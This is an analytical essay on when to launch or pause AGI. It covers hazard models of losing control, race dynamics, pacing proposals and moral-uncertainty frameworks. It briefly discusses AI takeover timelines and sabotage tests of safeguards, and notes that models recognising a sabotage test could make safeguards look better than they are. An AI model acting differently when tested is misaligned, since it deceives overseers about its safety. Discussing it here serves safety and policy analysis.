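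Benefit and danger are less closely linked in specialised systems. Carlsmith's argument applies to AI that has advanced abilities, makes and carries out plans, and understands how gaining power over people would help it. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is far better than any human at its task, but it neither makes plans nor understands how power would help it. If systems like it could deliver most of the medical gains, people could have those gains with a small fraction of the risk. However, the recent mathematical results came mostly from general-purpose models, which developers are also training to plan and act on their own.

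## Does delay buy enough safety?

Every calculation of how long to delay AGI needs an estimate of how fast delay reduces the risk, and writers have mostly guessed. Binder's timing rule uses an illustrative 10% a year. Bostrom assumes the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for a few months once AGI exists, and more slowly after that. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses 8.3% a month, or about 64% a year. Halving the risk takes almost seven years at Binder's rate and eight months at Gan's.

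### What a month of delay does

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan models the transition, 18 months long at full speed, for which the AI Futures Project puts the risk of losing control at 75%. The hazard is the chance per month of irreversibly losing control of AI, given that this hasn't happened yet, and it equals

(h + k × speed) × exp(−S).

The first term, h, is state hazard, the danger of operating a model of a given capability for a month. The second is step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of every later model, so a technique learned early keeps reducing the risk.

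A lab that halves its speed takes the same steps over twice as many months. The total step hazard stays the same and the total state hazard doubles, so slowing down raises total risk unless safety knowledge grows enough in the extra time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same accounting to argue that faster growth can lower total risk. In Gan's scenario, if safety research produced no new knowledge, cutting capability research from 50% of a lab's computing power to 7.7% would lengthen the 18 months to 30 and raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

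For a short pause, the sum is simple. Let m be the fraction of later hazard that a month's research removes, A the total hazard still ahead, and w the hazard of running the current model for a month. The pause lowers the risk if

m × A > w.

At the start of Gan's scenario, A is 1.386 (a 75% chance of catastrophe) and w is only 0.0024, because the first model isn't very dangerous. With m at 8.3%, a one-month pause lowers the risk from 75% to about 72%.

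About 0.065% of people now alive also die during the month. If a catastrophe would kill everyone and a success would prevent all these deaths, the pause is worthwhile for people now alive when m × A exceeds w + 0.00065. The table scales Gan's hazards to other levels of risk.

| Risk at full speed | Fall in risk from a one-month pause, at Gan's rate | Monthly safety progress needed for the pause to benefit people now alive |
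|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.0 points | 0.2% |
| 25% | 1.8 points | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.8 points | 0.8% |
| 5% | 0.4 points | 1.4% |

At a risk of 5%, an early one-month pause would be worthwhile even if safety research were six times less productive than Gan assumes, and at 75%, even if it were about forty times less productive. Discounting the future at 3% a year and assuming life after AGI is twice as good raises the 0.8% in the third row to about 1.8%, still far below 8.3%. However, these results assume that the pause stops everyone at the frontier and has no side effects.

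In the model, later pauses help less because the AI that people keep using during the pause is more dangerous and less of the hazard is still to come. If safety research keeps its usual 5% share of computing power, a pause that begins after month 15.9 raises the risk.

### Where the 75% and the 8% come from

Gan's main question is whether a regulator can promise to limit both the hazard and the delay. The hazard limit is about 4.9% a month for three companies together. The delay limit is 12 months for any advance in capability, so that a rival can't take the lead.

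Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, and bringing it down to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the lab does only safety research, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The original 18 months plus the 12 months of permitted delay give the regulator 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can both meet the ceiling and stay within the permitted delay.

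He then describes a policy that can keep them if productivity is at least 0.69 times what he assumes. The lab stops capability research for a year and puts all its computing power into safety. It then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, so an eighth of it can do the capability research that would have taken half of the original amount. The rest goes to safety, and customers get nothing until month 30.

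| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe | Services lost over five years | Over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% | none | none |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 times | 8% | 13% | 100% |
| The same | As assumed | 2% | 13% | 100% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then share the spare computing power with customers | As assumed | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |

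Gan compares 8% with 75%, but the two figures are based on different productivities. At the same productivity, the gap would be wider. The last row shows the value of better information. A regulator who could rule out any productivity below the assumed one could keep both promises by giving up 4.1% of five-year services instead of 13%.

The five-year loss looks small partly because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, a thousandfold increase in five years, so most of the services come late in the period. If growth slowed after month 30, the same lost services would be a larger share of the total. His measure of services also leaves out deaths during the extra year.

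The hazard ceiling is looser than it sounds, since staying at it for 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. The policy carries much less risk because the hazard stays well below the ceiling until near the end.

These figures are all illustrative, not estimates of the real risk. The 75%, the 18 months, the three companies and the year a rival would need to catch up come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers its figures "for the sake of example". Gan chose other inputs as illustrations, including how a lab divides its computing power and the equal split between state and step hazard.

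The 8.3% has the weakest basis. The AI Futures Project guessed that a regulator who capped each company's risk could reduce the total risk from 75% to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to have this effect. His scenario can't be evidence that delay works, because the effect of a delay is one of its inputs, but it does show what else follows if the guess is right.

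### Early or late, and at whose expense

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when the risk of going too fast is higher and AI is capable enough to help with alignment. For similar reasons, Bostrom advises hurrying to AGI and then pausing. In Gan's main scenario, by contrast, the best time for a 12-month pause is the very beginning. If the lab moves its capability research to safety during the pause, the risk falls from 75% to 15%.

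Waiting to pause is better if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of what researchers learn on the first model no longer works on the last. The best pause then starts in month 9 and leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. So even under these assumptions, pausing early gets most of the benefit. Pausing very late is much riskier, since the lab may already be running a dangerous model.

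A lab can also increase safety research without slowing capability research, by taking computing power from customers. In Gan's companion paper, this lowers the risk from 75% to 51%. Letting the regulator slow capability research as well, with the same loss to customers, would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point.

This result depends on how much computing power customers start with. If capability research uses more than about 64% of the total, slowing it sacrifices less for the same safety. Gan notes that at least 73% of one leading lab's computing spending in its 2026 accounts went to uses other than serving paying customers, so a slowdown may be the better option for that lab.

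### A speed limit that follows the evidence

A regulator who doesn't know how dangerous AI is can adjust the rules as evidence arrives. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes two ways of learning about a technology. Scaling it up reveals its effects but can't be undone if they turn out to be bad. Waiting also brings information but delays the benefits.

In their model, the technology is either good or bad for society. The firm developing it knows at least as much as the regulator, but it gets an outsized share of the gains or bears too little of the harm. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in charge, and forbids the firm to go further. The regulator updates this limit as new evidence arrives.

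Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no tax or other rule in their model does better in the worst case than this limit, whatever the firm privately knows and however its interests differ from society's. The limit restrains a firm that wants to go too fast. If a firm stays below the limit despite having more to gain from speed than society does, it probably knows something worrying, and its caution helps everyone. They also show that no other rule does as well in the worst case without giving the regulator a reason to abandon it later.

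The proof supports a particular kind of rule but doesn't determine how strict it should be. To set the limit, a regulator still has to judge how likely the technology is to be bad. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to allow for safety research that can turn a bad technology into a good one over time. The regulator then needs to know how quickly that happens, a number Gan also lacks. The model also has only one firm.

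### Rivals

Competing companies may build AGI even if each of them thinks it is a bad bet. Suppose the first of two companies to build it has a 50% chance of gaining 100 and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each company loses 150. The company that builds it expects to lose 25 on average, so a company with no rivals would not build it. But if its rival is certain to go ahead, a company expects to lose 75 by staying out and only 50 by joining the race with an even chance of winning. Both companies therefore join, although both would be better off if neither did.

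*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each improve the outcome in some circumstances.

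A race like this isn't evidence that the companies expect it to end well. It also changes how much a safety measure helps. If one company slows down alone, a rival may launch first at the same or higher risk, and the world then gains little from the delay.

In the two-company example, though, each company would stay out if it were sure the other would too. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when firms that care only about profit can restrain themselves without government. In its model, two firms each choose a speed from zero to full, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

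Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20% a year if they race, and by 10% if they go at half speed so that safety can keep pace. Both firms do better at half speed if racing brings a risk of disaster above 10% a year. One of them might still gain by racing while the other holds back, so the risk may have to be higher than that before restraint can last. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low and only restraint when it is high. At intermediate risks, either can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

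Restraint is easier if safety research moves quickly and firms are patient, and harder if firms can hide their most capable models, because a firm that cheats can then build up a lead before its rival notices. Outside inspectors could therefore make restraint possible even if they never stopped a firm from building a model. But restraint also depends on the companies believing in the danger. In the example above, two firms that put the risk at 2% a year would race even if the true figure were 30%.

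### Slowing down in practice

Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies have signed an open letter asking the government to help develop ways to slow, or "pace", automated AI research. In September 2026, Amodei proposed such a slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes the proposal's three stages: independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination among labs in democratic countries, and eventually some agreement that includes China. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, but President Trump rejected the idea, and Chinese state media called it an attempt to hold China back.

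Amodei followed with *Part 2* on 30 November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls this substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Other news may have contributed, but investors don't seem to have regarded the delay as a serious loss.

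He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The waiting periods have a larger effect if companies keep them up throughout.

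| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026) get similar results in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, but they use the same model, so this is not independent confirmation. They explain that the delay is short because researchers carry on with the previous AI, which is only slightly less capable. They also quote Amodei's September argument that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, but the longest wait in the table adds less than half a year.

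However, days of delay are an incomplete measure of safety. Anthropic says it will use the six weeks to make its systems more secure and better aligned, and that work could be useful even if the wait delays the next dangerous capability by only three days. A rule can also delay capabilities a lot and do little for safety. Gan tests a rule like Amodei's waiting period, but with a much longer lag of 21 months, under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Its effect ranges from a 36-point fall in the risk of catastrophe to a 12-point rise, because it slows development most in the late stage, when the current model is already dangerous. Requiring minimum shares of computing power to go to safety and customers lowers the risk in every case, by 15 to 71 points.

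Amodei rejects a full pause. He calls it infeasible, says authoritarian states must not build AI first, and believes AI can be built safely. Lifland replies that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it needs an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

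How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down alone depends on how much China relies on following it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models and methods. If the United States slowed down, China would have less to learn from. The article concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or research methods would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

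### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom's paper on timing lists many ways a pause, or the campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and leave people unwilling to pause again when it matters. If governments ignore the calls for a pause and nothing terrible happens, the people who gave the warnings lose credibility. A short pause might also turn into a permanent ban.

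A pause might move development to less careful companies or countries, into secret programmes, or into the military through a national security exemption. Countries might accuse each other of cheating, and enforcement might require surveillance powerful enough to support a dictatorship. Poor regulation might divert people from safety work to paperwork. A pause also means living longer with the dangers of existing AI, without the help that better AI might give.

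The last worry is an overhang. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may leap ahead when the pause ends. In Gan's model, this leap can reduce risk because the lab passes through the dangerous stages more quickly. Even if safety research made no progress, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk of catastrophe by 4.7 points. But he assumes that each step is equally dangerous at any speed. If fast steps are more dangerous, which seems likely because people have less time to notice problems, the overhang could raise the risk.

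Supporters of a pause have answers to many of these objections. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international ban that would put large collections of AI chips under monitoring and outlaw publishing research on more efficient methods. This would limit both secret projects and the overhang, though it would strengthen the worry about surveillance and control. They think governments could agree to the ban because a superintelligence would kill their citizens no matter who built it.

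The economic cost of a pause may also be smaller than it seems. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that existing AI could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommend preparing now to slow AI research later if the danger proves real. That would reduce the chance of pausing too early, but it only works if AI doesn't advance faster than governments can act.

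How much Bostrom's list of side effects should count against a pause depends on the risk without one. Yudkowsky puts that risk above 95%, so a pause that backfired could add less than five percentage points, while one that worked might remove most of the danger. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, a pause could lower it by at most ten points but raise it by far more. People therefore disagree about the side effects partly because they disagree about the risk without a pause, and better evidence about how pauses go wrong would not fully resolve that disagreement.

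Whether to pause now also depends on estimates of how much time is left. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, by thezvi, reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI might take over within six to twelve months and that he calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better. A pause now might well be too early for someone who expects AGI in 2040, but on Christiano's timeline, waiting could mean missing the last chance to pause.

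### What measurements would help

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, but parts of the question are testable. Suppose testers have AI agents attempt sabotage 1,000 times, and a company's safeguards miss 100 of the attempts. If Gan's figure of 8.3% a month is right, a year's progress should cut the misses to about 36 for equally capable agents. If safety research is only 0.57 times as productive, there should be about 55 misses. A test of this size would be just large enough to distinguish these two results. More than 55 misses would mean that safety research is too unproductive for any policy to both stay under Gan's ceiling and meet his deadline.

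Researchers could also apply last year's safety methods, unchanged, to this year's strongest models. If methods that cut misses from 100 to 36 on the old models do the same on the new ones, the knowledge carries over fully and an early pause is worthwhile. If they cut misses only to 60, half the knowledge, in Gan's sense, has been lost, and the case for pausing later is stronger.

The timing of incidents should indicate the balance between state and step hazard. If serious failures cluster in the weeks after a new model first runs, that would point to step hazard, which a pause stops. If failures continue at a steady rate, a pause would leave much of the danger in place unless companies also restricted their existing models.

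Measuring the delay itself is harder. If the AI Futures Project is right, the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay is far too small to see in data on AI progress, since capabilities vary by more than three days' progress from one model to the next. A company would have to wait months to produce a measurable effect, and measuring it would require a comparison with a similar company that didn't wait.

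All these tests use present models, but most of the danger in Gan's scenario comes from much stronger ones, with three-quarters of it falling in the last three months. Evidence that safety methods keep working from one generation of models to the next would be a reason to trust them for the following generation, but a weaker reason to trust them for the one after that. Models that recognise the sabotage test could also make the safeguards look better than they are.

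A measurement would also settle little unless the people in charge had said beforehand what result would change their minds. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would discover this, and asks Amodei whether he would want a pause that included every country and company. If he would, he and Lifland differ mostly on whether China would agree to it; otherwise, they differ on how much the extra time would improve safety.

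## The same numbers under different frameworks

Suppose everyone agreed that AGI is ready to launch today with a 20% risk of misalignment, that safety work lowers that risk by 10% a year, and that the background risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1% a year. They could still disagree by more than 30 years about when to launch, because they value the outcomes differently.

### A timing rule that includes the misaligned future

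Binder's timing rule treats a misaligned future as worthless. To relax that, let v be the value of a misaligned future as a share of an aligned one. If the two are equally good, v is 1, and if the misaligned future is worse than extinction, v is negative. As a share of a certain aligned future, a launch in year t is worth

exp(−ht) × (1 − (1 − v) × p(t)).

The expected loss from misalignment is (1 − v) × p. Waiting shrinks it at a rate of r × (1 − v) × p, but exposes the remaining value to the background risk, at a cost of h × (1 − (1 − v) × p). The two are equal when

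p = h / ((1 − v) × (r + h)).

Humanity should launch once the expected loss falls to h/(r + h), which is about 1% here for any v. The wait is therefore less sensitive to v than one might expect. Moving from v = 0 to v = −1 doubles the loss from misalignment, but the risk halves every seven years, so the wait grows by only seven years. If v is above 0.95, a 20% risk is already low enough to launch.

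Discounting the future at a yearly rate ρ has the same effect as adding ρ to the background risk. For people now alive, Bostrom's rule uses their own death rate instead. The waits in the table are illustrative, calculated from these rules and Jones's growth model with γ = 2, not taken from a published comparison.

| What counts | Launch when p reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| All future welfare, v = 0 | 1.0% | 30 years |
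| All future welfare, v = 0.9 | 9.9% | 7 years |
| All future welfare, v = 1 | any level | none |
| All future welfare, v = −1 | 0.5% | 37 years |
| All future welfare, v = 0, discounted at 1% a year | 9.9% | 7 years |
| Jones's planner, AGI raises growth from 2% to 10% | 1.8% | 24 years |
| Jones's planner, AGI also halves the death rate | 6.0% | 12 years |
| Life-years of people now alive (40 without AGI, 1,400 with it) | 19% | 3.5 months |
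| The same, with the actual death rate of 0.8% a year | 6.7% | 11 years |

(Bostrom's own figure for the second-last row is eight months. He treats 10% as the total fall over a year, which makes safety progress slightly faster.)

Some of these frameworks give similar results despite their different ethics. Jones's planner discounts the future and cares about consumption, yet waits almost as long as a total utilitarian if AGI only makes people richer, because people whose utility is already near its ceiling gain little from an earlier launch. The average view also gives a wait of 30 years if the people who live after a successful launch are better off than everyone before them and far outnumber them, because it then amounts to maximising the chance of success, as the total view does.

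The result in the discounted row is sensitive to its assumption that the years before the launch are worth nothing compared with the years after. The wait is 7 years under that assumption, 13 years if life after AGI is twice as good as life before it, and 31 years if it is no better. The last two rows use the same ethics, but their waits differ by more than a decade because one row uses a more realistic death rate.

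### When the facts matter more than the ethics

The next table changes only the speed of safety progress. Gan's rate is the 64% a year he assumes for research on advanced systems.

| What counts | No progress | 1% a year | 10% a year | Gan's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All future welfare, v = 0 | no wait | 79 years | 30 years | 5.2 years |
| All future welfare, v = 0.9 | no wait | no wait | 7 years | 3.0 years |
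| All future welfare, v = −1 | no wait | 148 years | 37 years | 5.9 years |
| All future welfare, v = 0, discounted at 1% | no wait | no wait | 7 years | 2.9 years |
| Jones's planner, faster growth only | never launch | 177 years | 24 years | 4.2 years |
| People now alive, 40 years against 1,400 | no wait | no wait | 3.5 months | 2.1 years |

At Gan's rate of safety progress, the best wait is between two and six years under all six views. Knowing the true rate would probably be more useful than knowing the true moral theory, since a total utilitarian's best wait ranges from 5 to 79 years depending on the rate. If progress is 1% a year, the choice of moral theory matters far more, and reasonable people could disagree by more than a century about how long to wait.

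The best wait also depends on the starting risk. With safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait for people now alive is a few months if the risk starts at 20%, but 15 years if it starts at 90%. Much of the apparent conflict between present and future people therefore depends on the risk being moderate and safety progress being fairly slow.

### Policies that several views support

Faster safety research is the clearest example. If extra funding raised safety progress from 10% to 20% a year, a launch after 10 years would have a 96% chance of a good outcome, the same as a launch after 30 years at the old rate. People now alive could expect about 1,070 years of life with the earlier launch and 676 with the later one. Cheap safety work is therefore good on nearly every view in the table and makes the views easier to reconcile. The exception is v = 1 or higher, where it has no long-run benefit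 but still protects people now alive.

A short pause once the system exists also has broad support, if Bostrom is right that safety work goes fastest then. On his illustrative schedule, with 5% progress a year after the initial burst, the best pause for people now alive is 1.3 years. The same pause is best for total utilitarians who think v is 0.9, and for those who think v is 0 but discount at 1%. Without discounting, the best pause for total utilitarians is 33 years at v = 0 and 67 years at v = −1. People who hold any of these views could therefore agree on the first 1.3 years, but they would disagree about what to do next.

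The two lengths of pause would also need very different political arrangements. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. A 33-year pause would need something closer to a global prohibition.

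The views differ on whether to hurry to build AGI in the first place. If safety research on today's systems removes 5% of a 20% risk each year, delaying AGI by a year lowers the risk by about one percentage point. For a total utilitarian with v at 0, that benefit is more than ten times the loss from background risk. For people now alive, the yearly death rate of 2.5% outweighs the benefit. The views also differ on policies that slow AI only as a side effect, such as taxes on data centres or limits on chip exports.

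### Weighing frameworks by confidence

Many people find more than one row of the table plausible. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a government that knows exactly how a carbon tax would affect present and future people but doesn't know how to weigh one group against the other. More facts wouldn't help, so the government needs a way to act while unsure about the ethics.

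A decision-maker could follow the theory it finds most likely. Someone 51% confident that only people now alive count would launch in 3.5 months, but would wait 30 years if that confidence fell to 49%. Newberry and Ord (2021) point out in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that the result also depends on whether variants of a view are counted as separate theories. If someone gives 40% to the view that only existing people count and 20% to each of three versions of the impersonal view, they would follow the first view even though they are 60% sure it is wrong.

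MacAskill and colleagues defend maximising expected choiceworthiness as a default. This means multiplying the value each theory gives an option by one's confidence in that theory, then adding up the results. The calculation is easy when the uncertainty lies within a single framework. For example, a total utilitarian who thinks v is equally likely to be 0 or 0.9 can use the average, 0.45, and wait 24 years.

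Comparing frameworks requires a common unit. A year of life for someone now alive seems a natural choice when the theories agree about what makes a life go well and disagree only about whose lives count. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, call this a content-based comparison. In one of their examples, humanity lasts another million years, with 7 billion people born each century and each living 100 years. That comes to about 875,000 future years of life for each person alive today. If a successful launch secured such a future, the best wait would be as follows.

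| Confidence that all future welfare counts | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 months |
| 0.1% | 4.5 years |
| 1% | 19 years |
| 10% | 28 years |
| 100% | 30 years |

Someone who is 99% sure that only existing people matter should still wait 19 years, even though, on the view they favor, waiting shortens each existing person's expected life by about 257 years. With a larger future of 10^16 lives, Bostrom's figure, a confidence of about 1 in 14,000 that future people also matter would be enough to justify the same wait.

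Greaves and Ord show that this happens quite generally. As the possible future population grows, the value at stake on the total view grows without limit, while on most rival views it stays bounded. The total view, or a close variant that counts only welfare above some minimum level, therefore eventually determines the choice, however little confidence one has in it. In their example, people now alive give up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The gain on the total view is 99 times as large as the loss on the opposing view, so a relative confidence of about 1% in the total view is enough to favour the sacrifice.

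Greaves and Ord discuss whether this is a reason to reject the method. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet, and naive expected-value reasoning implies that you should hand it over. But people also insure their homes against fires with a less than 1% chance of happening, and this isn't considered fanatical. Greaves and Ord think extinction risk is more like insurance, because the total view is a serious theory and probably deserves a confidence of at least 1%. That is a good answer to someone who wants to ignore the total view completely, but it is less convincing at a confidence of 1 in 14,000. They accept that some people will reasonably take the result as an argument against the method.

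One alternative is to give each theory the same range, scoring its best option 1 and its worst 0. With equal confidence in the two theories and a choice of launch dates between 3.5 months and 30 years, the best wait is 11 years. Adding "never launch" to the options cuts the wait to 5 years, even though neither theory favours it, because it stretches their ranges by different amounts. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, suggest avoiding this by ignoring options that are worse than some alternative on every theory. This seems sensible, but it doesn't explain why two theories should have equal ranges when one of them implies that vastly more is at stake.

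### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) proposed imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and called the idea a kind of metaphor. Newberry and Ord later worked out how the vote might go. The delegates negotiate while believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a small minority has something to bargain with. The option with the most votes then wins outright. (Real legislators would notice the deception, but imaginary ones needn't.)

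If the two main views have 50 delegates each and the delegates don't compromise, they expect an even chance of launching in 3.5 months or in 30 years. Under that lottery, people now alive would get 898 years of life on average, and the chance of a good long-run outcome would be 88%. A guaranteed 10-year wait is better on both counts, at 1,019 years and 92%. Both groups of delegates should prefer any wait between about 6 and 17 years to the lottery.

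If the impersonal view has 10 delegates out of 100, the range is roughly one to six years, whereas the calculation in years of life gave 28 years. Many people like the parliament mainly because a theory's delegates can't gain seats by claiming that more is at stake. A total utilitarian would object that extinction is important because so much is at stake, and that the parliament ignores this.

The parliament doesn't determine which compromise within the range to choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the vote with the Nash solution, a standard formula from bargaining theory that maximises the product of each theory's gains over some fallback, with each gain raised to the power of one's confidence in that theory. The result depends heavily on the fallback. With equal confidence in the two views, the solution is to launch after 11 years if the fallback gives each view its worst date in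 the range, and after 6 years if the fallback is never launching. If the fallback is an immediate launch, the solution is to wait only about five months, since people who care only about those now alive lose almost nothing if there is no agreement. Theories don't actually negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen without an agreement that could settle which fallback to use.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, partly because bargaining gives a different answer when several decisions are bundled. Delegates for future people might accept an earlier launch in return for a much larger safety budget, a trade they couldn't make if the parliament settled the launch date separately. Bundling seems better here, but considering every related decision at once is impossible in practice.

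Newberry and Ord see a more basic problem, which is that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A vote on the launch date alone should avoid this, because such a cycle requires each of the three options to be someone's last choice, and neither early nor late launchers would put the middle date last. Cycles could still arise once the parliament also had to decide on budgets, treaties and the rights of AIs.

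A simpler solution for money is to divide it between the moral views one finds plausible. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers someone whose confidence is split 60/40 between favouring global health and favouring the long-term future, and the proposal that she divide her donations the same way. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a version in which agents for each theory receive a share of one's resources and can then bargain with one another. A foundation could divide its grants between medicine and AI safety in this way, but the decision to launch AGI can't be divided, because AGI can't be launched for some people and held back for the rest.

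A parliament can also include views that don't assign values to outcomes. Someone who thinks a launch is wrong without public consent may have no number to put into an expected-value calculation, and inventing a very large one would let that view decide everything. If this view had 20 of 100 delegates, they could offer to support a ten-year wait on condition that a public vote comes before the launch. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2024) considers how moral uncertainty bears on the justification of laws as well as personal choices. A law on AGI would also require deciding whose confidence determines the number of seats, since a total utilitarian and a 70-year-old patient would allocate the seats very differently.
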